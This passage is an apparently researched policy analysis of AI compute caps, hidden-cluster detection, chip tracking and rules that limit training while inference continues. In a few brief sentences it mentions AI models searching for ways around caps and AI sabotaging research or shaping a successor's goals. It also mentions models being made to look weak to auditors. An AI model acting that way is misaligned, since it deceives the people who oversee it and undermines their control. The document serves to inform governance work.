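Neither 10^27 cap would have barred any model known in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, one of the highest estimates at the time. Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders can't be sure whether any model of late 2026 has crossed 10^27. The hardware to do so exists, since Colossus 2 could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 16 days if it were used for a single run.

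*A Narrow Path* also limits the speed of clusters, which makes it much stricter than its cap on runs suggests. A cluster at the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, would need more than three years for a run the size of Grok 4's, and few companies would wait that long for a model. Colossus 2 has nearly 150 times the permitted speed, so its owner would have to split it into many separate clusters. Aguirre's plan has no equivalent limit, which makes it the loosest of the four in practice.

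### Why the caps have to fall

Algorithmic progress weakens a fixed cap every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today. The last column shows how many chips a treaty could leave unmonitored and still keep the original four-year margin.

| Years from now | Compute needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s | Unmonitored H100s allowed |
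|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 4 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months | 2 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks | Less than 1 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days | Less than 1 |

Within three years, inspectors would have to track individual chips. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt governments could monitor these machines and think it would be wrong to try.

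If algorithmic progress cut compute needs threefold each year, a training run capped at 10^24 FLOP would match a 2025 frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP after about 5.7 years, and one capped at 10^25 FLOP after about 3.6. A single breakthrough could shorten these times considerably. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equivalent to almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. But small runs would catch up more slowly if many improvements mainly helped large ones, or if the cap also restricted experiments.

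*A Narrow Path* aims for 20 years, which is a long time for a fixed cap to remain effective. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year for that long, a capability that now takes 10^27 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^17, which one H100 can supply in ten minutes. That extrapolation isn't credible, but even a much slower decline would make a fixed cap ineffective well before the 20 years were up.

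All four proposals provide for changing the numbers:

- Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of the coalition's technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China, approves it by consensus.
- Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to review the limit regularly. The panel would lower it when a model reached a known score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed.
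- In ControlAI's version of the licensing scheme, an AI Safety Board sets the thresholds with advice from scientists.
- Aguirre calls his limits "adjustable as appropriate". An international agency could lower them to offset better algorithms, or raise them if developers could guarantee safety.

The voting rule in the first of these is a weakness because either government can block a reduction in the cap by doing nothing. With rapid algorithmic progress, the cap has to fall repeatedly to keep its original effect. If cuts were automatic unless both governments agreed to stop them, neither could block them alone. Scher and colleagues instead rely on banning the research that makes cuts necessary, which raises other difficulties.

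### Too strict or too loose?

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Developers can use scaling laws, which are based on small runs, to estimate how well a larger model will predict text. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that it is hard to infer real-world abilities from better text prediction, and that the laws hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. A cap on capability itself would avoid the first problem, but developers can't measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it, and by then it may be too late.

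MIRI concedes that a cap set too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value. Its main reply is an analogy to a driver in fog, who should brake hard if they know there is a cliff somewhere ahead. The treaty would also limit the loss. People could keep using every model that already existed, including those far above the cap, and the technical body could exempt work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP.

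One objection to the 16-chip limit is that it is stricter than necessary. Runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP haven't caused a catastrophe, and an unmonitored 16-chip cluster would need 1,980 years to match one. If the goal were to keep such clusters 50 years away from the 2025 frontier, and algorithms improved tenfold in that time, a 64-chip limit would be safe enough. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, a tenfold improvement takes about two years, so the higher limit works only if the research ban is very effective.

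Delay has already used up part of MIRI's safety margin. MIRI chose its cap of 10^24 FLOP in late 2025, expecting a treaty to take one or two years to come into force. After a year of threefold gains in training efficiency, a run of that size should now achieve roughly what 3 × 10^24 FLOP did then. MIRI believed at the time that efficiency had recently been improving much faster than that, in which case even more of the margin is gone.

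The stronger objection to caps at 10^27 is that dangerous models may fall below them. Aguirre largely accepts this, writing that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent disruptive human-level AI unless it is quite low. He means his cap as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence. For models below the cap, he would require developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence to get a regulator's approval before training, and would hold them liable for harm even without fault. ControlAI's brief would similarly ban some capabilities at any level of compute, including AI that improves other AI. These rules cover the gap only if regulators can recognize a dangerous system in time, and people proposed compute caps because that is difficult.

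A low cap also has a weakness, because it leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Anthropic now reports that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research work, so that condition is at least partly met. A treaty that took effect today with a cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop the next generation of large models, but companies would still have models that can search for ways around the cap.

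On balance, 10^24 FLOP is a more credible cap for a halt than 10^27, because without a cluster limit the higher cap would now permit roughly what the industry is already doing. The lower cap would also require far more inspection and diplomacy. Participants in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed even about what role training compute should play in thresholds, so expert opinion doesn't settle the matter.

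### Legal thresholds that forbid nothing

Existing laws use similar numbers to decide which developers take on extra duties. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* (2024) describes Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Among other duties, the model's developer must notify the European Commission, and may have to do so before training is complete, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines. A developer that meets its duties can train a model of any size.

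The United States had a weaker rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and data centers with a capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s and fast internal networks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used a compute threshold to define which models it covered, but the governor vetoed it.

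*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would impose requirements on developers who cross a compute threshold, but would not ban large training runs outright.

The legal effect of a compute threshold therefore depends on the rule attached to it. Training a model with GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be illegal under Scher and colleagues' treaty and under a strict cap of 10^25 FLOP. It would require a license under *A Narrow Path* and registration under Aguirre's plan. In the EU, the developer would have to notify the Commission and manage the model's risks, but could still train a larger model.

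## Could a hidden AI cluster be found?

A cap on clusters or training runs does little unless someone can find violators' chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but one of 1,000 could look like a hospital in a satellite image. In less than a month, that smaller cluster could finish a training run that the strictest treaty draft forbids. Enforcement would therefore depend more on recording where every chip goes after it leaves the factory than on searching for hidden clusters.

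Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks:

- keep monitored chips within the rules
- bring newly made chips under monitoring
- find existing chips that their owners haven't declared

They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention goes to the first task. They expect the third task, finding hidden clusters, to become unworkable first, because smaller clusters become dangerous as algorithms improve, and small clusters are harder to find. The other two tasks also get more expensive, but they deal with chips that inspectors already know about.

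### Searching for existing chips

Most owners would presumably declare their chips when a treaty took effect, so inspectors would only have to search for the rest. They could start with sales. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million to named companies. Another 1.1 million went to Chinese buyers and 3.4 million to other owners, which include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, and research laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could identify many of these owners, which would leave around a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

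The bound is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI estimated total sales and divided them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' figures and news reports, rather than tracking individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's stock of its own chips at between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range wider than the supposed bound. The data also don't show where chips are, so a company whose purchases are well known could still have an undeclared site.

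Treaty inspectors would have better information. Scher and colleagues want chipmakers and distributors to hand over their sales records for the previous few years. They argue that even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that its analysts had located 46% of the world's AI compute as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. They search satellite images for cooling equipment around a building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The analysts have concentrated on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, so much of the remainder may be easy to find. But they report that they can miss sites below 100 MW, which attract less publicity, and some Amazon buildings that hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

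Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that clusters can be reliably detected from satellite images alone down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The table combines their descriptions with the time each cluster would need for a training run at 50% utilization and 16-bit precision.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
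| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 231 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 63 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 231 days | 630 years |

Satellites are fairly well suited to enforcing a cap of 10^27 FLOP, since any site that could break it within six years is large enough to recognize. They are poorly suited to enforcing a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which much smaller sites could break in weeks. They would also become poorly suited to enforcing the higher cap if governments lowered it to keep up with better algorithms.

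The 10 MW limit is based on a single study. Joshua Clymer built a classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the test did not cover sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

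The limit may also be too optimistic. Searching a whole country is harder than classifying known sites. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms. More efficient chips would also fit more compute under the limit. At Lake Mariner's efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold about 14,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records could narrow the search, because AI data centers draw a high, steady load day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines alone. A 1 MW cluster's load looks like that of a cold-storage warehouse or a large hospital. Utilities would also have to share their records, and a government running a secret cluster would be unlikely to encourage that.

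All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that someone could deliberately hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they describe the evidence on concealment as thin.

People may notice a cluster that satellites miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates human intelligence, including spies, leaks and whistleblowers, as highly feasible within a year. Large sites have more employees who might talk than small ones do. Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of finding a cluster would together have an 88% chance. But a government that takes secrecy seriously would probably reduce all three chances at once.

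### Tracking new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC uses these machines to make almost all advanced processors. It also dominates the advanced packaging that joins an AI processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

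Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Since every processor needs packaging and memory, inspectors could compare the counts at each stage and investigate any gap. The treaty would by default forbid sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to buyers outside the system. A factory whose output inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. In the worst case, governments could halt production altogether, which is feasible because they would have only a handful of factories to close.

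A registry would record each chip's owner and location after installation. It would also have to cover chips at the end of their lives. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 paper, argues that a registry would be especially useful against training spread over many small sites. Such training is less efficient than training in one place, so a hidden project would need more chips in total and would have to keep more of them out of the records.

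Inspectors would need to check that chips stay at their registered locations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews methods that governments could introduce in about a year. Inspectors can visit and compare serial numbers. They can also pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy, which is too little time to retrieve chips that had been moved far away.

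A third method uses signal delays. A server at a known location sends a message to a chip, and the chip replies with a signature from its secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. The method only works once a chip is installed and connected, so it can't track chips in transit. It also relies on the security of the key, the servers and the network between them.

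The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether such tracking is practical. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). As of mid-November 2026, the bill was a candidate for inclusion in the Senate's annual defense bill.

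Even good tracking of new chips would not cover older ones. A cluster hidden before tracking began could probably run for years, because chips wear out slowly. Staff at a US supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia chips each year.

Tracking also depends on chipmaking staying concentrated. Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper specifications. A system that covered only TSMC and its suppliers would miss any AI chips made in Chinese factories, so China would have to admit inspectors to its plants. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that chipmaking might be less concentrated by the time new security features for chips are developed and widely used. That is a good reason to start with a registry and factory inspections, which don't require new chips.

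### Checking what monitored chips are doing

The most reliable way to keep a known cluster within the rules is to switch it off. Inspectors can confirm that a building has no power without learning anything about the owner's software. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the last resort that makes this problem solvable. But most proposals would let chips keep doing permitted work, so inspectors would have to learn what the chips are computing without exposing corporate or military secrets.

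Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification for such agreements. One uses security features inside the chips. Another uses external taps that record data passing between chips, and a third uses external sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence.

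The technical layers have to show that the declared work is genuine and that the chips did nothing else. For a training run, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the work on a cluster that both sides trust, and check that they got the same result. Sensors would provide an estimate of the site's total computing. A large gap between that estimate and the declared work would suggest that the chips had also run something else.

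These estimates would have to be very accurate to enforce a low cap. In 30 days, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents at 50% utilization performs about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the sensors were off by 10%, inspectors could overlook 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for a training run above Scher and colleagues' limit. The same error would barely matter under a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

Only some of these methods are ready to use. The table draws mainly on Ansari, who rated 20 mechanisms, and on Baker and colleagues.

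| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and whether they are running | Usable now |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Hidden sites or undeclared work | Usable now, though nobody knows how well they would work |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Location checks by signal delay | How far a chip can be from a known server | Prototype exists |
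| Power sensors and network taps | Whether a site's activity matches its declared work | Needs research and testing |
| Repeating declared training | Whether a run happened as the developer described | Needs research and testing |
| Secure meters inside chips | How many operations each chip performed | Needs research, then years to spread |

Inspection is ready to use, but inspectors can't watch every site continuously, and people can deceive them. Prosecutors in a 2026 US smuggling case allege that the defendants staged equipment for an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to read hardware labels and also test that the hardware works.

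One advantage of network taps, which are still in development, is that operators could add some versions to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic for later checking, but the design is still schematic. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, not to withstand a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

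Experts disagree about how soon the technical layers could work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that governments can't verify rules on data center computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate assumes that algorithms improve rapidly and that developers can train models across many small sites. Their plan includes a data center that both sides have inspected, where agreed software could check secret material and reveal only the result. Experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board gave estimates for verification hardware ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

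A treaty that started in 2027 would therefore have to rely on inspectors, cameras and chip shutdowns. These methods would be enough to enforce a near-total halt at known sites, but they would be much less reliable for a treaty that let large clusters keep running and banned only certain uses.

### What happens after a violation?

Finding a violation stops it only if someone acts. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and explicitly leave the response unspecified. Avellar and Grunewald stress that their methods only detect violations, and that investigations and penalties have to follow.

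When the violator is a company, its own government can use ordinary law. Under US export rules, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security can impose civil penalties and the Justice Department can prosecute. Cloud companies can suspend a customer's access. But Avellar and Grunewald describe the Bureau as short of funds and reliant on outdated technology, and they suggest that accredited private auditors do part of the checking.

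A government that breaks a treaty is much harder to punish, and it may deny the violation. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as itself a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Other parties would then not have to prove what was inside a closed building, but they would still need to know which building to ask about. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s partly because they focused on individual facilities. The agency later began to assess all the information it had about a country's nuclear capabilities.

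Some proposals, including Aguirre's, would use chips that need regular permission to keep working. If a chip's owner broke the rules, an authority could refuse to renew the chip's digital license. In one design from the research organization RAND, the chip would then fall to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari says these off-switches need further research and expects many governments to reject them, because whoever controlled the licenses could shut down another country's AI. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of the switches, which would reduce the risk of abuse but could let a violator's allies block a response. The switches would not affect hidden chips made before the scheme began, because those chips would not have them.

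A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 231 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, which leaves time to discover the run and stop it. The same cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in six hours, before any treaty body could meet. Closing the site afterward would not undo the violation, because the owner could already have copied the model elsewhere. Under a low cap, penalties would therefore have to work mostly as a deterrent, and governments would need to agree on them beforehand.

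## Can training be limited while inference continues?

Governments could enforce a near-total halt with today's methods, but that would also cut off a billion users. A limit on development alone looks more attractive because companies would keep selling access to their existing models, and only the next generation would arrive late.

Company finances make it look workable to limit training while inference continues. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, estimates that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in sales in 2025 and spent about $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers and another $4.1 billion on compute for research and development. Sales more than covered inference, but R&D turned the surplus into a loss. If every developer had to cut R&D at the same time, each would save money that it now spends partly to keep up with the others.

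The savings would be smaller than they appear, because customers pay for the newest models and developers have already committed to buying far more compute. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's chip contracts total about $800 billion. If development were limited, the company would have to find customers for most of that capacity.

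### Where training ends and inference begins

A rule could in principle ban any change to a model's internal numbers while letting companies run the model as it is. That would have suited the models of 2020, when development mostly meant one long run over a body of text. Much of development now consists of inference:

- In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each task, all of them by inference, before the developer updates it.
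- To make synthetic data, a model writes text or solves problems so that a later model can learn from the results.
- In automated research, AI agents write code, run experiments and analyze the results.

If a rule banned only updates to models, a company could spend the ban running its existing models to produce training data, then train on it afterward. If the rule also banned producing the data, inspectors would have to distinguish that work from serving customers, even though the chips perform the same operations in both. Developers use many of the same chips for training and inference, so counting chips doesn't show how much computing goes to each.

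One way to address this is to classify inference by who receives the output. The rule would allow inference for paying customers but count inference for the company's own researchers as development.

### The AI Futures Project's proposals

*How to pace the US frontier* proposes limiting training while inference continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in August 2026, shortly after employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing. The group developed the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative.

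The simplest proposal is a pause, in which companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. Auditors wouldn't need to decide what counts as training, because all internal use would be illegal. But the rule would also stop safety research on the company's own chips, and it wouldn't stop human engineers from making inference cheaper. Companies might also stockpile training data for later. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap, and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

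A longer-lasting rule would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for external inference and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, or donate that 25% to outside safety nonprofits. At most 5% would remain for making models more capable. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their external services. Otherwise, a developer could sell inference to a contractor and buy the output back as training data.

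Companies would have to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it from capability research, and much work is both. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay for the work and share the results with its competitors. But researchers who had to publish everything might avoid experimenting on the company's production code, which would make their safety work less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the safety floor at about 5% and let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design. Auditors could approve further redactions. If the research improved safety without adding much capability, the floor would rise to 25%.

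Publication weakens the motive for cheating, but it also gives any capability gains to developers the rule doesn't cover, including foreign ones. The AI Futures Project is wary of making the United States publish all its AI research if other countries don't, and the same concern applies, on a smaller scale, to publishing the research done with a quarter of each company's compute.

As an alternative to the floors, the group suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. This rule doesn't limit training. A company could train as large a model as it liked and sell it to the public immediately, but its own researchers would have to wait nine months to use it for AI research.

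In the long run, the group would prefer to cap risk itself, perhaps at 1% existential risk a month for each company, as estimated by independent assessors. It admits that this system would take longer to set up and that a government could abuse it more easily, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgment was biased.

### One million chips under the 70/25 rule

The table shows how a company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents might divide them today, with estimates based on Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and Downing reports that less than a third of it went to serving customers, so the table puts Anthropic's R&D share at two-thirds. OpenAI's R&D share in 2025 was about half. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has estimated that safety work used 6% of its research compute in July 2026. The table uses the same share for OpenAI,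 which is an assumption.

| Use | Divided like Anthropic's | Divided like OpenAI's | Under the 70/25 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 333,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Safety research | 40,000 | 30,000 | 250,000 |
| Capability research | 627,000 | 470,000 | 50,000 |

Capability research would lose about nine-tenths of its compute. A company like Anthropic would also have to sell twice as much inference as it does now, which would probably mean cutting prices. If it couldn't find the customers, the limit would become tighter. For example, if customers wanted only 350,000 chips' worth of service and idle chips didn't count toward the floor, the company could use 500,000 chips in total, and only 25,000 of them for capability research.

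The limit loosens as the company grows. If its fleet quadruples every year, as OpenAI's has, its 5% grows as follows.

| Years from now | Total H100-equivalents | 5% for capability research | Combined floors needed to keep it at 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 50,000 | 95% |
| 1 | 4 million | 200,000 | 98.75% |
| 2 | 16 million | 800,000 | 99.7% |

After about 19 months, a company that started with OpenAI's division of compute would have as much compute for capability research as it had before the rule. It would still have far less than it would have had without the rule, so the floors would cause a lasting delay but would not cap the compute used for capability research.

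In the model from Whitfill and colleagues, that delay is roughly 19 months. A fixed percentage of a fleet grows as fast as the fleet, so the rule would set progress back once, after which progress would gradually return to its old pace. The delay shrinks to about 13 months if the safety research yields as much capability progress as another 5% of the company's compute, as the AI Futures Project assumes. Both figures assume that the company keeps expanding just as quickly, but it might not, since 95% of each new chip's time would have to go to customers or published research.

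A cap on the number of chips used for capability research, or floors that rise as fleets grow, would avoid the erosion. The AI Futures Project instead wants the government to measure the capabilities of the companies' internal models and adjust the floors in response. Companies would then have a reason to make their models look weak. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on AI research tasks and seeing what they can do.

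### Whose compute counts?

A percentage rule also has to define the company's total compute, which is difficult when some of the compute running its models belongs to another company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on compute that may be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If a regulator added compute on that scale to the example company's million chips, the total would be 1.25 million, and the allowance for capability research would rise from 50,000 to 62,500 chips even though the company was serving no additional customers.

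The problem is worse for developers inside larger companies. Epoch AI can't cleanly separate Google DeepMind's frontier work from the compute that supports Google's other products. Five percent of DeepMind's estimated 1.6 million H100-equivalents is 80,000, while five percent of Google's own chips would be at least 155,000. Advertising systems could also help fill the quota for external inference. A workable rule would have to exclude unrelated products and count only compute that the developer could redirect to research.

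### When each rule would slow progress

The AI Futures Project modeled the floors as starting at "Automated Coder", the point when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its researchers' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

In the AI Futures Project's modeling, floors that stay at the same percentage add most of their extra time at relatively low capability levels. One reason is that the group expects progress to speed up as AI takes over research. For example, suppose an early stage would take twelve months at full speed and a later one would take one month. A rule that tripled both would add 24 months to the early stage and only two to the later one. The group considers this a serious drawback because it wants the extra time late in the process, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research.

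Compared with the floors, the nine-month rule allows faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. This is because the faster AI improves, the weaker the permitted research assistants are relative to the newest model. When the time horizon doubles every seven months, a nine-month-old model has about 40% of the newest model's horizon. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it has about 18%, and at a doubling time of one month, it would have 0.2%.

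This gives the rule some appeal to people who doubt that AI research will accelerate, since it would have few downsides if they were right. The rule would also delay when an AI system becomes capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. And the public would get new models before the companies' own researchers could use them, giving society more time to respond to each advance.

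The rule's weak point is enforcement. Auditors would have to decide whether each use of a recent model counts as helping with AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this, and would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but it would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. A reader of the project's blog raised the harder problem of deciding when training ends. Developers often keep improving a model after its first release, so a regulator would have to say which changes restart the nine months. Companies might put off safety fixes if small updates restarted the period, but if they didn't, a company could call a major improvement a small update.

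On balance, the nine-month rule matches the danger better, but the floors would be easier to enforce. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing one, though it would consider combining the nine-month rule with a floor for safety research.

### Checking the split

To enforce a floor on external inference, auditors have to know who asked for the output and where it went, which they can't learn from measuring the chips. Training usually draws more power than inference and produces large peaks when thousands of chips work in step, so a power meter might expose a conventional training run at a site that is supposed to serve customers. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, considers it an open question whether this would still work if the operator tried to disguise the training. Even an accurate meter couldn't distinguish a customer's coding agent from the company's own research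 agent, because both run inference.

Recomputing random samples of the company's declared work has a similar limitation. If the company had misreported 5% of jobs in a way that rerunning would expose, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. But a match confirms only that the declared model produced the declared output from the declared input, not that the request came from a customer. The method also has to allow for models that answer the same prompt differently each time. Baker and colleagues outline possible solutions to this problem.

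Accounting would be simpler if a developer trained models in one group of data centers and served customers from another, because auditors could count the chips in each and watch what moved between them. But the developer couldn't use the serving chips for research when customer demand was low. Auditors would also need to check that researchers weren't among the customers.

Network limits could help keep training out of sites meant for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. The outside links could carry text to users, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't need to see any code. But network limits alone only weakly constrain some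 modern training methods.

People with access to the company's records could check the split between training and inference more directly. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have the same access as trusted employees. They could compare chip-use logs with customer accounts and invoices, then check whether output from customer services had reached the training data. METR's 11-week review at Anthropic is the closest precedent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to go further by embedding evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measures such as how the company allocates its compute.

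So far, that access is voluntary. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that a company can cooperate while the findings are harmless and restrict access once the findings would interfere with training. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry, and a binding floor would need something similar.

Whistleblowers would be a useful backup. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough on their own if the penalties were harsh. A company that secretly moved 100,000 chips into capability research would need many engineers to keep quiet. Whistleblowers would help less with ambiguous cases, such as a project that its staff sincerely regard as safety research.

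For a rule within one country, auditors with legal powers are the best of these options, with whistleblowers as a backup. Separate sites would make the auditors' work easier, and recomputation could confirm parts of the records. The Institute for Progress agrees that the United States may be able to enforce domestic limits today through the threat of legal action, without new technology. Rival governments would have less reason to trust each other's auditors or records, so an international rule would need better technical checks.

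### The case for preparing first

The Institute for Progress proposes slowing risky AI research only if AI crosses certain thresholds. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A threshold might be an AI system that can efficiently break a widely used form of encryption, or a safety incident that causes more than a set amount of harm. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute and staff from the risky research to inference and new applications, or to work on making AI safer and society better able to withstand its effects.

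This would direct compute to similar uses as the 70/25 rule, but only once there is a specific danger. Even then, capabilities could keep improving faster than they do today. The design also depends on someone choosing good thresholds in advance, and the Institute for Progress offers its examples only as illustrations.

For now, the institute recommends preparing and does not argue that current levels of automation justify pacing. It wants early measures to meet five tests:

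- They target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They are cheap, or useful for other reasons, if the risks turn out to be low.
- They don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They don't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It also proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, a field in which barely 50 people work worldwide.

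The consortium would run a contest in which teams operate clusters of under 1 MW and make mock agreements with each other, for example to allow inference but no initial training runs. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement unnoticed and to teams that proved another team had broken one. The institute also lists much harder rules to test, such as allowing reinforcement learning only if it makes a model better aligned with human intentions. It warns that such a rule may be impossible to verify even in principle.

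One argument for starting now is that if AI research caused visible harm before anyone had prepared a more precise tool, politicians might impose blanket bans on data centers, which would restrict useful services along with risky research. Preparation is also easier to defend while the evidence is uncertain. The institute noted that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. METR later found faster progress, which makes a long preparatory period harder to justify.

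The AI Futures Project is more willing to act early. Some of its staff think aggressive pacing would already be clearly beneficial, and others expect it to be neutral or slightly beneficial. They all support immediate trials, especially of a safety floor between 5% and 20%. A trial would let auditors practice on real company records, which a contest between small clusters can't do.

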